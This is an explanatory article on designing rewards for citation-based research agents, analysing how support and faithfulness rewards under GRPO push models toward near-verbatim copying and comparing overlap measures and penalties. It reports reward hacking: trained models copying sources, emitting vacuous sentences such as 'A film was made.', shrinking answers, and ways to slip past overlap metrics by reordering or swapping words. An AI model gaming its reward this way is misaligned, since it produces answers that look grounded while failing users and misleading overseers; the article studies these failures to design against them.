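# Reward designs that discourage near-verbatim copying in research agents

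## Why does a reward for supported claims teach a research agent to copy?

A research agent is a language model that searches for sources, reads them and writes a long answer with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell such systems under the name "deep research", and several academic groups have built open ones. The citations let a reader check each claim against its source. Language models often write claims that their sources do not support, so developers have begun to train them with a reward for supported claims. A claim is supported if the cited or retrieved text entails it, whatever words the claim uses.

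A source almost always supports a sentence taken from it, so an agent rewarded for supported claims can raise its score by near-verbatim copying, which means presenting its sources' sentences as its own, either unchanged or with trivial edits. The resulting answers pass the support check but show little about whether the agent can state a finding correctly in its own words, which is most of what a user wants from a synthesis.

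*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent as working in a loop. At each step the model reasons in text, calls a search tool, attaches a citation or writes the final answer. Whatever a tool returns goes into the model's context, and the next step builds on it. The paper's agent, DR Tulu-8B, can search the web and scientific papers and open web pages. It cites individual snippets of text, while many commercial systems give only a link to a page.

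A long answer has no single correct version to check it against, so training needs a model to score it. A verifier is a model trained only to estimate the probability that a set of passages supports a sentence. A judge is a general language model that gives a score based on written instructions, often a list of criteria called a rubric. Developers use verifiers mostly for a faithfulness reward, which is the share of an answer's sentences that the verifier rates as supported. They use judges for rubrics and for citation rewards, which credit claims whose cited sources are relevant and support them.

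### From a score to a trained model

The usual training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, typically eight, and the reward function scores each one. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in answers with a negative one. Most runs add a KL penalty, a term that keeps the model's output close to the starting model's.

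Dividing by the standard deviation in this procedure removes the scale of the scores. If seven of eight answers tie and the eighth is ahead, its advantage is about 2.5 whether it leads by 0.05 or by 0.5. A small but regular reward for copying can therefore affect training as strongly as a large one, if the answers in the group differ little in other ways.

The other feature is that GRPO gives each token the advantage of its whole answer. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu et al., 2026) gives a small example. One answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and scores 1. Another has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence, and scores 2/3. In a group of these two, GRPO reinforces all of the first answer, including the copied sentence, and discourages the two supported sentences in the second along with the unsupported one. The second answer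 would also have scored 1 if it had left out the unsupported sentence.

### A citation reward in detail

DR Tulu's citation reward is a good concrete case, because Shao and colleagues publish the whole formula. The procedure first extracts the claims from the answer, each with the IDs of the snippets it cites. A judge then reads each cited claim next to its snippets and gives two scores:

- support, r: 1 if the snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly do, 0 if they do not;
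- relevance, p: 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim, 0 if they are not.

The two combine into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of r and p:

F1 = 2rp / (r + p)

A fully supported claim with a relevant citation gets 1, a partly supported one gets 0.67, and a claim that scores zero on either support or relevance gets 0. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one. The claim gets 0 if it did and 1 if it didn't.

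A separate format score is the fraction of the cited IDs that match a snippet the agent really retrieved. With F1 averaged over all claims, the total is

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × format score

No term in this formula depends on wording, so an agent that rewords a fully supported claim risks losing reward and cannot gain any. Suppose an answer has ten claims, all with valid IDs. If the agent copies each claim from the snippet it cites, the judge should find all ten fully supported with relevant citations, and the reward is 1. If the agent rewords all ten and the judge rates three of them only partly supported, the average F1 falls to 0.9 and the reward to 0.94. The reward falls even though the reworded answer may well be better written and the judge may have been too strict about the three claims.

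Shao and colleagues name verbatim copying of retrieved text, done to maximise citation precision, as an example of the reward hacking that can appear during training. Their main safeguard is a judge that scores each answer on a rubric that changes as training proceeds, and the citation reward only supplements this score. The citation reward was also active for only about a third of the run. They switched it off after 650 steps, when it had converged and its many calls to the judge were slowing training, and switched it on again for steps 3,350 to 4,000 because citation quality had dropped. DR Tulu is therefore a clear example of the incentive, but a weak test of its effect when little else competes with it.

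Other agents are trained with similar rewards. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) gives +1 for a step that parses correctly, is consistent and cites valid source IDs, and −1 otherwise. It also gives a score between 0 and 1 for how well the evidence supports the answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) combines citation-aware rubrics with a reward for the correct final answer in a variant of GRPO. It gives a good reason for rewarding support, which is that rewarding only the final answer lets agents take shortcuts and invent facts.

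### Why copying raises the score

Simple arithmetic gives the size of the incentive to copy under a faithfulness reward. Pham and colleagues count a sentence in an answer as copied if at least half of its words lie inside verbatim matches of five or more words with the passages, and as authored otherwise.

Let an answer have n sentences, and let ρ be the share of them that are copied. Let s_c be the support rate of the copied sentences, that is, the fraction of them that the verifier accepts, and s_a the support rate of the authored ones. The answer then has ρn copied sentences, of which the verifier accepts s_c·ρn, and (1 − ρ)n authored sentences, of which it accepts s_a·(1 − ρ)n. The reward R is the total accepted, divided by n:

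R = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

The expected reward is linear in ρ, and its slope, s_c − s_a, is the support gap. When the gap is positive, each sentence the model copies instead of writing raises the expected reward by the gap divided by n, even though the model's own sentences have not become more reliable.

Pham and colleagues found a positive gap in every case they tested. They sampled eight answers per question from four models that had not been trained on this reward, using four sets of questions. For Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, the verifier rejected 15.3% of authored sentences and 4.2% of copied ones on ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers. So s_a is about 0.85 and s_c about 0.96. Verifier error may account for some of that difference, though human annotators also find a gap.

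With these rates, an answer in which 30% of the sentences are copied has an expected reward of

0.85 + 0.3 × 0.11 = 0.883

and one in which 80% are copied has

0.85 + 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.938

The model could also reach 0.938 while still copying at 30%, but it would have to raise the support rate of its own sentences from 0.85 to about 0.93, which means cutting its errors by more than half. That is hard to learn from a single number per answer. Copying more is easier to learn because the model already copies in many of its samples, and GRPO only has to make this more frequent.

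The incentive to copy varies a lot with the material. On ClapNQ, where each question comes with one passage that contains the answer, Qwen3.5-9B's gap is only 2.5 percentage points. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions that the retrieved passages often answer poorly, the gap is 20.9 points. The reward for copying is thus largest where the model makes the most mistakes in its own words, and the questions people give to research agents probably resemble ELI5 more than ClapNQ.

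The formula holds the two support rates fixed, but in practice they could change with ρ. A model might copy only when a question is easy, for example. Even so, Pham and colleagues found that among answers to the same question, those with more copying earned more reward, as the formula predicts. This held for every model and every set of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of the eight answers raised the copy share, the fraction of words inside verbatim matches, in every case. GRPO also compares the rewards of answers within a group, so the incentive to copy exists before the first training step.

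### What training on the reward produced

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the faithfulness reward with plain GRPO (no KL penalty). They used one pass over 3,689 questions, each supplied with its passages. The prompt included the instruction to write "in your own words". They trained Llama-3.1-8B the same way. The table gives the results on ASQA.

| | Qwen3.5-9B before | Qwen3.5-9B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
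|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness reward (%) | 87.1 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 99.8 |
| Copy share (% of words) | 38.8 | 72.8 | 45.5 | 4.6 |
| Answer length (words) | 74 | 14 | 24 | 8 |
| Answers with no authored sentence (%) | 15.4 | 81.0 | 47.9 | 5.2 |
| Exact match (%) | 45.5 | 27.6 | 35.2 | 0.5 |

Exact match is the share of the reference short answers that appear in the model's answer, so it measures whether the reader learns what the question asked for. For Qwen3.5-9B, it fell from 45.5 to 27.6 while the reward rose almost to its maximum. Answers shrank within the first quarter of training, and the copy share passed 70 by the middle. At the end, four in five answers contained no sentence of the model's own. Instructing the model in the prompt to use its own words did not prevent this, because the reward gave no credit for following the instruction.

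The copy share in the table counts words, while ρ counts sentences, so 72.8% can't be used as ρ in the formula. At the original support rates, the formula gives an answer copied from beginning to end a score of 0.96. The trained model reached 0.989, so something other than copying must have contributed, probably length. Because the reward is a share, leaving out a doubtful sentence raises it, just as getting the sentence right does, and an answer of 14 words has little room for doubtful sentences.

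Rewarding supported claims does not always teach a model to copy. Llama-3.1-8B copied more than Qwen3.5-9B before training, but training nearly eliminated its copying. It learned instead to write vacuous sentences, which are easier to produce because they count as supported by the question alone and need no evidence. Its most frequent sentences after training were "A film was made." and "A song was released." The verifier accepted nearly all of them. The support gap explains why copying earns reward, but it does not predict which of the available exploits a model will learn in a given run.

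Each of these results comes from a single training run, and the models were given their passages instead of searching for them, which makes the task simpler than a research agent's. The effect does not seem limited to GRPO. Pham and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO, which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favor the one with the higher reward, and the copy share rose to 53.4%. It rose to 44.9% even when the two answers in every pair had nearly equal copy shares. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO kept copying at its original level but led to other faults.

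### An early case: summaries trained on human preferences

Language models copied under a reward for accuracy before there were research agents, and before automatic verifiers were a source of reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Human labellers saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then tuned the summariser to score well on that reward model, while a KL penalty discouraged it from drifting far from the original model.

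After 60,000 such comparisons, the model had become what the researchers called a "smart copier", although it had no built-in copying mechanism. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail, but it copied selectively, usually skipping greetings and other preamble.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. First, the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying. Second, the original model sometimes copied and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced the copying. This is the same support gap, with people in place of the verifier. The researchers' own check of 30 summaries per dataset supports this. The copying model had 26 accurate TL;DR summaries and 29 accurate news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on human-written summaries.

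Ziegler and colleagues' other explanation is that some labellers may have checked whether a summary repeated the text instead of whether it was true, because the first check is much quicker. The labellers' preferences support this. They chose the copying model over summaries written by people 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on CNN/Daily Mail, and they slightly preferred a baseline that only repeated the first three sentences to the copying model. Accuracy alone hardly explains such large margins, and Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers were judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

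When the same training began from the model that had already learned from human-written summaries, whole-sentence copying was only 6% on TL;DR and 30% on CNN/Daily Mail. But the resulting model was far less accurate, with 11 and 20 correct summaries out of 30, respectively. It often paraphrased badly, swapping names or merging sentences that did not belong together. Labellers preferred the copying model to it 80% and 74% of the time.

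## Which copying should a reward discourage, and how is it measured?

In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, the summariser that copied was far more accurate than the one that wrote its own sentences. Discouraging every match with the source would sacrifice that accuracy, so anyone designing a reward needs to know which matches harm the reader.

A marked quotation puts the source's words in quotation marks next to a citation. The reader knows whose words they are and can find them in the source with a text search. The remaining risk is that the words meant something different in their original context.

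Names, figures, definitions and the text of laws have to match the source, because changing them makes an answer wrong or vague. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that biomedical terms and definitions are hard to paraphrase without losing precision. Rewording a standard term such as "95% confidence interval" doesn't help the reader.

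Close paraphrase keeps the structure of the source's sentence and swaps a few words. It gives the reader little more than a copy would, and a text search for it no longer finds the original. Each swapped word may also change the meaning.

When an agent copies a sentence without marking it as copied, the sentence is usually accurate, but the reader may mistake one source's opinion for a conclusion the agent drew from several. The sentence may also contain phrases such as "our results" or "last year" that made sense only on the original page.

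### The case for copying

Both human readers and verifiers find fewer errors in copied sentences. RAGTruth is a collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported parts. Using these marks, Pham and colleagues found errors in 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of authored ones, out of 131,087 in total. The error rate fell steadily from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copying to 0.6% in the tenth with the most. Some of this gap may arise because models copy when a passage answers the question directly, and such answers are easy to get right in any wording.

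Long and colleagues saw a similar pattern across six models on RAGTruth's 839 questions. The models that copied more had fewer unsupported words, and the researchers concluded that models should learn to copy more. Their main example is medicine, where a doctor who rarely sees a certain disease, or a patient with nobody to ask, often can't tell whether a model has distorted its source. An answer made up of the source's own sentences can't be distorted by rewording, and it shows the reader the evidence directly.

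They first wrote three prompts that produce answers with a lot of copying:

- CP-Order picks whole sentences from the passages and puts them in a sensible order, adding nothing.
- CP-Link does the same but adds linking sentences of up to 15 words.
- CP-Refine has one prompt write an answer and another review it, for up to five rounds, until a copying score passes a threshold.

DeepSeek-V3, a large model, wrote six candidate answers to each training question, one with each of these prompts and three with ordinary prompts. Long and colleagues filtered the candidates for support, copying, relevance and fluency, and a judge compared the rest in pairs. The winner became the preferred answer for training with DPO. If a question had a known answer, the researchers added it to the end of the winner and added wrong answers to the other copying candidates. They used only 365 questions, each of which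 gave about five training pairs.

The resulting models, called CopyPasteLLM, were tested on FaithEval, whose passages contradict common knowledge so that a model scores only by following the passage. Accuracy was 92.8% for the version built on Llama-3-8B, 89.3% for Mistral-7B and 92.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. These scores were 12.6, 12.2 and 24.5 percentage points above the best alternative method for each base model, and one of those alternatives used 18,000 training examples.

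The comparison favors CopyPasteLLM somewhat, because 241 of its 365 training questions came from FaithEval (Long and colleagues tested on the other 759 FaithEval questions). ConFiQA, another set with altered passages, is a cleaner test because none of it was in the training data. On ConFiQA, the Llama-3-8B version scored 5.4 to 9.2 points higher than the best alternative that also had not trained on it. Average accuracy over the three models also rose on ConFiQA's harder questions with unaltered passages, from 84.5% to 94.4%.

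It is less certain how much of this comes from copying. Accuracy fell when Long and colleagues built the training pairs without the copying answers, so copying contributed. But accuracy fell much further, often close to the level of the untrained model, when they left out the added right and wrong answers. The benefit also depended on the passage stating the answer. CopyPasteLLM raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 76.8% to 84.6% on biomedical questions where experts had readily agreed about what the text showed, but lowered it from 46.4% to 44.9% where they had first disagreed.

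These tests reward a model for treating the passage it is given as correct, and Long and colleagues told their judge to assume that it was. A research agent finds many sources, some wrong or conflicting, and copying doesn't help it determine which are right. The paper's conclusion is therefore broader than the strongest part of the case, which is that reproducing a reliable source's words is safer than rewriting them when the source states the answer outright.

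### What readers gain and lose

Long and colleagues did not test their answers on readers. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, compared how people rate and check answers that keep more or less of their sources' wording. They defined five "operating points":

- extractive: a list of snippets from the sources, like a page of search results;
- quoted: word-for-word quotations in quotation marks, with a few words to join them;
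- paraphrased: sentences that give the same information as the cited quotations in new words;
- entailed: sentences that claim no more than the cited quotations support, but may leave things out and draw conclusions;
- abstractive: sentences that may also include claims without a citation.

Worledge and colleagues built a system for each, using GPT-4 to write all but the extractive answers. GPT-4 produced the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive answers by rewriting the quoted one, so the differences between them come mostly from the writing, not the evidence. They also included Google's Gemini and a version of GPT-4 that wrote its answer before a Google service added citations. Thirty-one annotators evaluated the answers to 480 questions, which included web searches, medical questions, questions that required combining several facts, and requests to explain something to a third-grader.

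Annotators found answers more useful the less closely the wording followed the sources. Worledge and colleagues report an increase of up to 200%, but this figure probably rests on rescaled scores, since on the 1-to-3 rating scale a 200% increase would mean going from the lowest rating to the highest. But annotators also needed over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, and up to three times as long for the most abstractive answers.

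Citation accuracy depended more on how the system worked. In the systems that started from quotations, 95% to 100% of citations supported at least one claim in their sentence, even after rewording. In the other two systems, a much smaller share of sentences had all their claims supported, at 43.4% for GPT-4 with citations added later and 15.0% for Gemini. Worledge and colleagues found only 3 faulty citations among 1,383 in quoted answers, and all 3 used the quotation out of context. One answer quoted a statement about property rights in India as fact, although the source was an exam question that asked whether the statement was correct.

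The most helpful result for designing a reward is that, for medical questions and questions that combined facts, annotators rated paraphrased answers about as useful as quoted ones, and only entailed answers as more useful. For example, one question was whether two films had directors from the same country. The quoted and paraphrased answers both listed facts about the films and directors without answering the question. The entailed answer was no, because one director was Argentine and the other British. Entailed answers were also shorter, averaging 33 words, compared with 57 for quoted answers and 60 for paraphrased ones. Paraphrasing alone helped mainly with the third-grader questions, where the sources' vocabulary was too difficult.

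Readers in this study therefore valued selection and conclusions more than new wording. A reward for different wording alone would push an agent toward the paraphrased answers, which take longer to check than quotations and are often no more useful.

The saving in checking time applies to marked quotation, since none of the seven systems was designed to copy without marking it. A reader could check an unmarked copy just as fast with a text search, but would have no sign in the answer that the text was copied. This also weakens Long and colleagues' claim that copied text is its own evidence, because their prompts include no instruction to use quotation marks.

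Commercial search tools have copied text without marking it as copied. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), 34 annotators evaluated four such tools on 1,450 queries. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. BLEU measures how many word sequences two texts share, here a sentence and the evidence that annotators found for it on the cited page.

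| | Citation precision (%) | Similarity to source (BLEU) | Perceived utility (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5 | 44.1 | 4.34 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7 | 22.3 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0 | 30.0 | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6 | 28.6 | 4.62 |

Across the four tools, citation precision correlates at −0.96 with perceived utility and at 0.80 with similarity to the source. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains both, because a copied sentence matches its citation but may not answer the question. For example, when they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, which were correctly cited but of little use as an answer.

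That explanation is plausible, but the correlations come from four data points, and Bing Chat accounts for most of the pattern. Among the other three tools, perplexity.ai had the highest precision and the lowest similarity to its sources. The utility ratings also differ by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

Both studies describe older systems. Liu and colleagues collected their answers in February and March 2023, and Worledge and colleagues collected Gemini's in August and September 2024. Newer models may make fewer mistakes when they paraphrase a source, but a paraphrase probably still takes longer to check than copied text, because the reader has to compare two different wordings.

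Pham and colleagues (2026) offer limited evidence. Their annotators compared two models' answers to 75 questions without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the model trained to earn credit only for its own supported sentences 22 times and the untrained model 12 times. The training changed the length and accuracy of the answers as well as the copying, so the result can't be attributed to copying alone.

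On this evidence, a reward should discourage unmarked copying and close paraphrase that only disguises it. It should not penalize marked quotations or fixed terms. The right amount of quotation depends on the task. Worledge and colleagues recommend quoted or extractive answers for lawyers searching case documents, and paraphrased or entailed answers for explaining medical records to patients.

### How the measures work

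To discourage copying, a reward needs a number for it. The common measures all compare sequences of words, but they count different matches.

- **Copy share** counts only the words inside long verbatim matches, ignoring capital letters. Pham and colleagues' cut-offs are five words for a match and one half for a copied sentence.
- **Coverage** is the fraction of words that lie inside a match of any length, even a single word.
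- **Density** uses the same matches as coverage but gives more weight to long ones.
- **Share of new n-grams** is the fraction of the answer's n-word sequences that do not occur in the source. With n = 2, it counts new pairs of neighbouring words.
- **Longest common subsequence** is the longest list of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the answer gives a score between 0 and 1, which is the precision version of a standard metric called ROUGE-L.

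Long and colleagues take coverage and density from work by Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) on news summaries. The procedure starts at the answer's first word and finds the longest run of words from there that also occurs in the source. It records this run as a fragment, moves to the next word after it and repeats. If no match starts at a word, it skips that word. For an answer A with |A| words and fragments f of length |f|,

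coverage = (1/|A|) Σ |f|

density = (1/|A|) Σ |f|²

An invented example shows how the measures differ. Suppose a source contains this sentence of 22 words:

> The trial enrolled 412 adults with mild asthma and found that the new inhaler reduced severe attacks by 31% over twelve months.

An agent could copy it exactly or write one of these versions:

- Light edit: "The trial enrolled 412 people with mild asthma and showed that the new inhaler cut severe attacks by 31% across twelve months."
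- Reordered copy: "Over twelve months, the new inhaler reduced severe attacks by 31% in a trial that enrolled 412 adults with mild asthma."
- Paraphrase: "In a year-long study of 412 people with mild asthma, severe attacks fell 31% with the new inhaler."

The light edit replaces four words and leaves matching runs of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 2 words. Its coverage is 18/22 = 0.82, and its density is (4 × 16 + 4)/22 = 3.1. The same method gives the rest of the table.

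| | Exact copy | Light edit | Reordered copy | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy share (matches of 5 or more words) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Density | 22.0 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Share of new two-word sequences | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Longest common subsequence / length | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Copy share doesn't distinguish the light edit from the paraphrase, because replacing every fifth word leaves no run of five copied words. A minimum of four words would raise the light edit's score to 16/22 = 0.73, but an agent could then replace every fourth word. A minimum of three would count the ordinary phrases "with mild asthma" and "the new inhaler", which would give the paraphrase a copy share of 0.33.

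Coverage has the opposite weakness, because it also counts wording that an accurate paraphrase should keep. The paraphrase scores 0.61 largely because it keeps both figures and the terms "mild asthma", "severe attacks" and "new inhaler". Lowering that score would mean making the terms less exact. Baseline coverage is also high on real answers. When Long and colleagues only told Llama-3-8B to rely on the passages, its median coverage was 0.55, compared with 0.84 for CopyPasteLLM. Density separated the two more clearly, at 2.7 and 10.5. But density grows with the length of the copied text, so an exact copy of a 10-word sentence scores 10 and one of a 22-word sentence scores 22, which makes it hard to set one threshold for all sentences.

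The longest common subsequence detects the light edit, which scores 0.82, just above the 0.8 threshold that Pham and colleagues use to identify near-copies. It misses the reordered copy, which scores about the same as the paraphrase even though two-thirds of its words lie in long verbatim runs. Copy share and the longest common subsequence therefore work better together. In this example, each of the three copies scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two measures, while the paraphrase does so on neither. An agent that reordered the sentence and replaced every fifth word could still go undetected by both.

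Of the measures here, only density and the share of new two-word sequences clearly separate the paraphrase from all three copies. The share depends heavily on sequence length, though. With five-word sequences, the light edit and the paraphrase both score 1. New words also raise the score even when they are padding or mistakes.

Even copy share can misclassify sentences that contain fixed terms. The sentence "The country joined the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1994" has 13 words, seven of which are the treaty's name. If the name appears in a source, the sentence has a copy share of at least 0.54 and counts as copied, although the agent could hardly have written it differently. This error is most likely in short sentences about laws, institutions or named studies.

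None of these measures accounts for quotation marks, so an honest quotation gets the same score as an unmarked copy. A reward could remove cited quotations before measuring the rest. It would then need some limit on quotation, or the agent could put its whole answer in quotation marks.

The measures also don't account for meaning. If the light edit said that the inhaler "raised" severe attacks instead of "cut" them, all its scores would stay the same. An overlap measure therefore needs a verifier alongside it, but verifiers are more likely to accept sentences that stay close to the source, even below the copying threshold. Pham and colleagues divided the authored sentences of two models, excluding vacuous ones, into three groups by their ROUGE-L similarity to the nearest source sentence. The training verifier accepted 74.8% of the least similar group, 86.2% of the middle group and 91.4% of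 the most similar. A model that stops copying to avoid a penalty can still get a higher reward by paraphrasing closely.

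## What does a penalty on overlap or a bonus for new wording do?

The most direct way to discourage copying is to include a measure of overlap in the reward, so that copying lowers the score. This term can take several forms, which differ in how much the agent gains by copying one more sentence.

Without such a term, the expected reward is R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a), where s_c and s_a are the support rates of copied and authored sentences and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the copy share c, which counts words, equals ρ. A designer can then:

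- subtract a penalty, R − λc, where λ is the weight of the penalty;
- subtract a penalty only above a threshold c₀, R − λ × max(0, c − c₀);
- multiply the reward by a copy factor, R × (1 − c);
- add a novelty bonus, R + μN, where N is the share of the answer's n-word sequences that are new and μ is the weight of the bonus.

The table gives expected rewards for s_c = 0.96 and s_a = 0.85, with both weights set to 0.11 and N = 1 − c. The last column shows how much the reward changes when the agent copies one more sentence instead of writing it, as a fraction of the credit for one supported sentence.

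| | 30% copied | 80% copied | Gain from one more copied sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No term | 0.883 | 0.938 | 0.11 |
| Subtracted penalty | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Penalty above a threshold of 0.5 | 0.883 | 0.905 | 0.11 up to the threshold, then 0 |
| Copy factor | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.74 to −0.96 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |

Under GRPO, a bonus for new wording has the same effect as a penalty on overlap. If c is the measured overlap, a bonus of μ(1 − c) equals a constant μ minus a penalty of μc, and GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group's average. The two differ only when they use different measures of overlap or when the bonus also depends on length.

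A threshold lets the agent use names and short quotations without penalty, but copying below it still raises the reward as much as it would with no penalty. In the example, the agent has no reason to stop at the threshold, because the penalty only cancels the gain from further copying. With a larger λ, the agent would get the highest reward by stopping there.

The copy factor is far stronger than the incentive it has to offset. A milder version, R × (1 − 0.13c), would give the two answers 0.849 and 0.840. Multiplying does have the advantage that a copied answer can never score below an empty one. With a large subtracted penalty it can, because an empty answer has no overlap. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that transcribes document pages, describes a similar problem, where subtracting a penalty for short outputs could rank an empty output above half a page of text. Its reward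 therefore penalizes short outputs only with a multiplying factor. It also multiplies some scores by one minus the fraction of the output that is runaway repetition.

### Choosing the weight

Pham and colleagues trained models on R − λc as a baseline and set λ to the support gap, s_c − s_a. This is the smallest value at which a copied sentence earns no more than an authored one. A smaller λ would leave some gain from copying, and a larger one would push the model further from the passages. With a gap of 0.11, the answers with copy shares of 0.3 and 0.8 score the same:

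0.85 + 0.3 × 0.11 − 0.11 × 0.3 = 0.85

0.85 + 0.8 × 0.11 − 0.11 × 0.8 = 0.85

An answer made up entirely of vacuous sentences, such as "A film was made," scores 1 − 0 = 1.0, because the verifier accepts all of them and they have no overlap with the passages. It would also score 1.0 without the penalty, but the penalty widens its lead over the answer with 80% copying from 0.06 to 0.15. The penalty removes only the gain from copying, and in Pham and colleagues' runs it led to more vacuous sentences and refusals.

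A single λ also can't match the gap on every dataset. Pham and colleagues estimated λ for each of four models from the model's own answers to the training questions, and the values ranged from 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.123 for Llama-3.2-3B. But Qwen3.5-9B's gap was 0.111 on ASQA and 0.043 on RAGTruth, the two sources of its training questions. At λ = 0.071, a copied sentence would still gain 0.04 on ASQA and lose about 0.03 on RAGTruth. Most of the incentive to copy would remain on questions like those in ELI5, where the gap was 0.209.

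The gap can also change during training. If the support rate of the model's own sentences rose from 0.85 to 0.93, the gap would shrink to 0.03, and a λ of 0.11 would make the penalty for each copied sentence 0.08 too large. A designer could re-estimate λ during training, but the reward would then keep changing.

The assumption that c equals ρ also fails for partly copied sentences. A sentence counts as copied once half of its words match, but the penalty is based on the number of matching words, so a half-copied sentence receives only half the penalty of a full copy. If the verifier accepts half-copied sentences nearly as often as full copies, copying half of each sentence still increases the reward.

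An experiment with a different kind of overlap suggests that picking λ by hand also has risks. *HAPO* (2025), which trains models to reason more briefly, subtracted from the reward the share of an answer's tokens that lie in repeated three-token sequences, with a weight of 1.0. Answers became shorter, but accuracy fell by a further 5%, 8% and 9% or so on three sets of mathematics problems. *HAPO* suggests that the penalty was too strong and recommends a lower weight and longer sequences. Correct mathematical working repeats many expressions, so penalizing short matches probably discouraged some necessary text.

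### The first novelty reward

The bonus for new wording comes from news summarisation. Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues (2018) wanted summaries that did not just copy long passages from the article. In *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, they added both a separate language model that helped the summarisation model choose words and a novelty reward for reinforcement learning.

The novelty reward starts from N, the share of distinct three-word sequences in the summary that do not occur in the article. A very short summary could reach a high N with a few new words, so the researchers multiplied N by a length ratio:

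novelty reward = N × (length of summary / length of reference summary)

total reward = 0.9 × ROUGE-L + 0.1 × novelty reward

ROUGE measures word overlap with a human-written reference summary. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared words and two-word sequences, and ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence. The table shows results on the CNN and Daily Mail validation articles.

| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | New three-word sequences (%) |
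|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.21 | 15.47 | 36.27 | 25.4 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.02 | 16.62 | 38.13 | 24.2 |
| ROUGE and novelty reward | 40.61 | 15.84 | 38.06 | 39.9 |
| ROUGE reward, with language model | 41.06 | 16.84 | 38.01 | 19.8 |
| ROUGE and novelty reward, with language model | 40.72 | 15.95 | 38.14 | 37.3 |

The novelty reward increased the share of new word sequences and slightly lowered ROUGE scores. The separate language model did not cause the increase, since the share was slightly higher without it. In summaries of the test articles written by people, 71.6% of three-word sequences were new, compared with 37.5% for the full model.

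Across all the model types that Kryściński and colleagues compared, higher novelty went with lower ROUGE, even though the reference summaries themselves contain a lot of new wording. The models' new wording was probably often not what a person would have chosen.

A baseline in the same paper shows how little a rise in novelty can mean. The researchers inserted random words that were absent from the article into the summaries of a model trained without reinforcement learning. New three-word sequences rose from 25.4% to 26.5%, and ROUGE-1 fell only from 39.21 to 38.62. (The paper gives the insertion rate as 0.0005 per word, but the results fit a rate about ten times higher, so this may be a misprint.)

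Five people then rated 100 summaries from the full model and two earlier systems on a scale from 1 to 10. The full model scored about the same as the others for relevance but lower for readability, at 6.35 compared with 6.76 and 6.79. The raters did not score accuracy separately, so the study doesn't show whether the new wording was also correct.

Later work on summarisation still aimed for new wording, but often without a reward for it. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) includes novelty in its survey of existing metrics. *Point-less* (2019) notes that the novelty measure favours very short summaries, and instead penalises the part of its network that copies words from the article. *A more abstractive summarization model* (2020) uses no novelty reward, on the grounds that changes to the model itself can make summaries more original.

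Those alternatives are hard to apply to research agents because a standard language model has no separate copying component to penalise. The length ratio is also hard to apply. It makes the novelty reward grow with length, so a summary twice as long as the reference gets twice the novelty reward at the same N. In news summarisation, comparison with a reference summary limits this growth, but an open research question has no reference answer.

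### Penalising only an unchanged copy

Other designers have penalised only exact copies, which avoids choosing an overlap measure. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries. The reward was NDCG@10, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results. The original queries already worked well, and even a sensible change could make the results worse, so models trained this way tended to return the query unchanged.

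SAGE subtracts a fixed amount p from the reward only if the output is identical to the input. Its prompt also encourages the model to explore different rewrites, whereas prompts in earlier work instructed the model to keep the query if it could not improve it. The researchers tested these changes on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents.

| | NDCG@10 | Queries changed (%) |
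|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows an unchanged query | 0.671 | 50.9 |
| Prompt that encourages rewriting | 0.694 | 95.1 |
| Prompt that encourages rewriting, with penalty | 0.692 | 99.8 |

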